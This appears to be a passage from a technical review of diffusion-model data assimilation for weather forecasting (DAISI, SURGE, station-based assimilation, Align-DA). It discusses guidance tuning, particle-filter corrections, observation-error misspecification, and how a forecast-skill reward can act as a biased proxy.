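Andrae, Wikingsson and colleagues (2026), in *DAISI*, use a whole forecast ensemble without retraining. They run the diffusion process backwards from each forecast to a partly noisy state that still carries information about the forecast, then denoise it with guidance from the new readings. The readings can hardly change the forecast if the process adds too little noise, and the result follows the climate too closely if it adds too much. They choose the amount by testing, and concede that the method does not sample the correct posterior exactly.

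The first test of DAISI used Lorenz-63, with one of its three variables observed. DAISI's typical error was 2.03, compared with 5.90 for the diffusion model without the forecast and 1.18 for a particle filter with 10,000 particles, which is nearly exact in such a small system. DAISI also adds fresh random noise as it runs the process backwards and forwards, and this noise did the job of inflation. Without it, the error was almost the same, but the ensemble's spread fell from about the size of the error to a third of it.

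On a simulated turbulent atmosphere with readings at 5% of the grid points, DAISI's error score was 1.73, compared with 2.35 for a localized ensemble Kalman filter. When the readings covered 25% of the points but were less accurate, the two scores were almost equal. Replacing the numerical forecast model with a learned one made no noticeable difference.

In one setting, some simulated instruments saturated, so that large values all gave nearly the same reading. DAISI worked best with its guidance multiplied by 20, even though it was given the true error variance of the readings. The multiplier probably compensated for errors in the guidance. A reward strength λ that gives good results is therefore weak evidence about how accurate the reward is.

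### Correcting guided forecasts with a particle filter

In *SURGE* (Wei, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the base model is the forecasting model, a diffusion model that generates the next state from earlier ones. Readings guide each forecast, and a particle filter then corrects the bias from that guidance. The filter weights each particle by the likelihood of the readings and by how probable the particle's path would have been without guidance.

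To see how the second weight works, suppose that in one step the unguided sampler moves a particle by a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1, and guidance adds a push of 1. If the random draw is 0.5, the particle moves by 1.5. The unguided sampler gives that move 37% of the probability density that the guided sampler does, so the particle's weight is multiplied by 0.37. With enough particles, these weights remove the effect of poor guidance.

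Wei and colleagues improved the results with only three or four particles. On radar images of storms in the United States, with readings at 10% of the pixels, the typical error of a guided model called FlowDAS fell from 0.066 to 0.051. In a simulated fluid with readings at 5% of the points, it fell from 0.87 to 0.67. But an ensemble Kalman filter had a slightly lower error than either corrected model when reconstructing the fluid from a coarse grid. Andrae and colleagues warn that reweighting brings back weight collapse in a similar method.

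The correction makes the sampler follow the base model's posterior more closely, so it cannot remove errors in the base model. Wei and colleagues state that the method's success depends on the base model's quality.

### A test with real weather stations

In both sets of radar experiments, the "readings" were pixels taken from the same images that the methods were reconstructing. *Generative Data Assimilation of Sparse Weather Station Observations at Kilometer Scales* ran a stricter test with readings from real stations. Its diffusion model was trained on analyses from a US forecasting system with a 3 km grid. Readings from 40 stations in the central United States steered the model, and its errors at other stations were about 10% lower than those of the US system's own analyses.

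However, the ensemble's spread was too small. This may be because the assumed observation error was too low, the base model produced too little variety, or the guidance was biased, and we can't tell which from the spread alone. The base model had also learned whatever errors the analyses contained, and readings from a few dozen stations can only partly correct them.

### What happens when the observation error is wrong?

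None of these results shows what happens when someone deliberately misstates the observation error, but we can calculate it from the formulas for Hodyss and Morzfeld's simple system. In the table, the true error variance of the readings is always 1.

| Assumed R | Fixed prior, actual error variance | Fixed prior, reported | Updated forecast, actual error variance | Updated forecast, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
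| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

When the assumed R is too small, both systems are far too confident. The system that updates its forecast still has about half the error of the other, because it combines many readings whose errors are independent.

A constant bias in the readings reverses the advantage of the updated forecast, because repeated updates average out independent errors but accumulate an error that every reading shares. If every reading is 1 too high and the assumed R is correct, the estimate is 0.51 too high with the fixed prior and 0.86 too high with the updated forecast. Adding the squared bias to the error variance gives mean squared errors of 0.76 and 0.99.

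This limits what the weather results can show about learned rewards. They do show that guidance can combine a generative model with outside evidence, and that the amount of noise and the guidance strength need tuning even when the evidence is sound. But a learned reward's error is fixed, so within one sample it acts like the constant bias. A system that works well with thermometers may therefore fail with a reward model of the same average accuracy.

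*Align-DA* (2025) comes closer to a learned reward. It fine-tunes a diffusion model for weather analysis with rewards for the accuracy of the analysis, the skill of forecasts that start from it, and its agreement with physical laws. It reports consistently better analyses. Unlike a score for good writing, forecast skill can be checked against later weather. It is still a proxy for an accurate analysis, because the forecast depends on an imperfect model. If that model makes each forecast 1 °C too cold, the analysis that gives the best forecast is 1 °C too warm. A reward for forecast skill alone would favour that analysis, and the good forecasts would hide the errors in both the analysis and the model.
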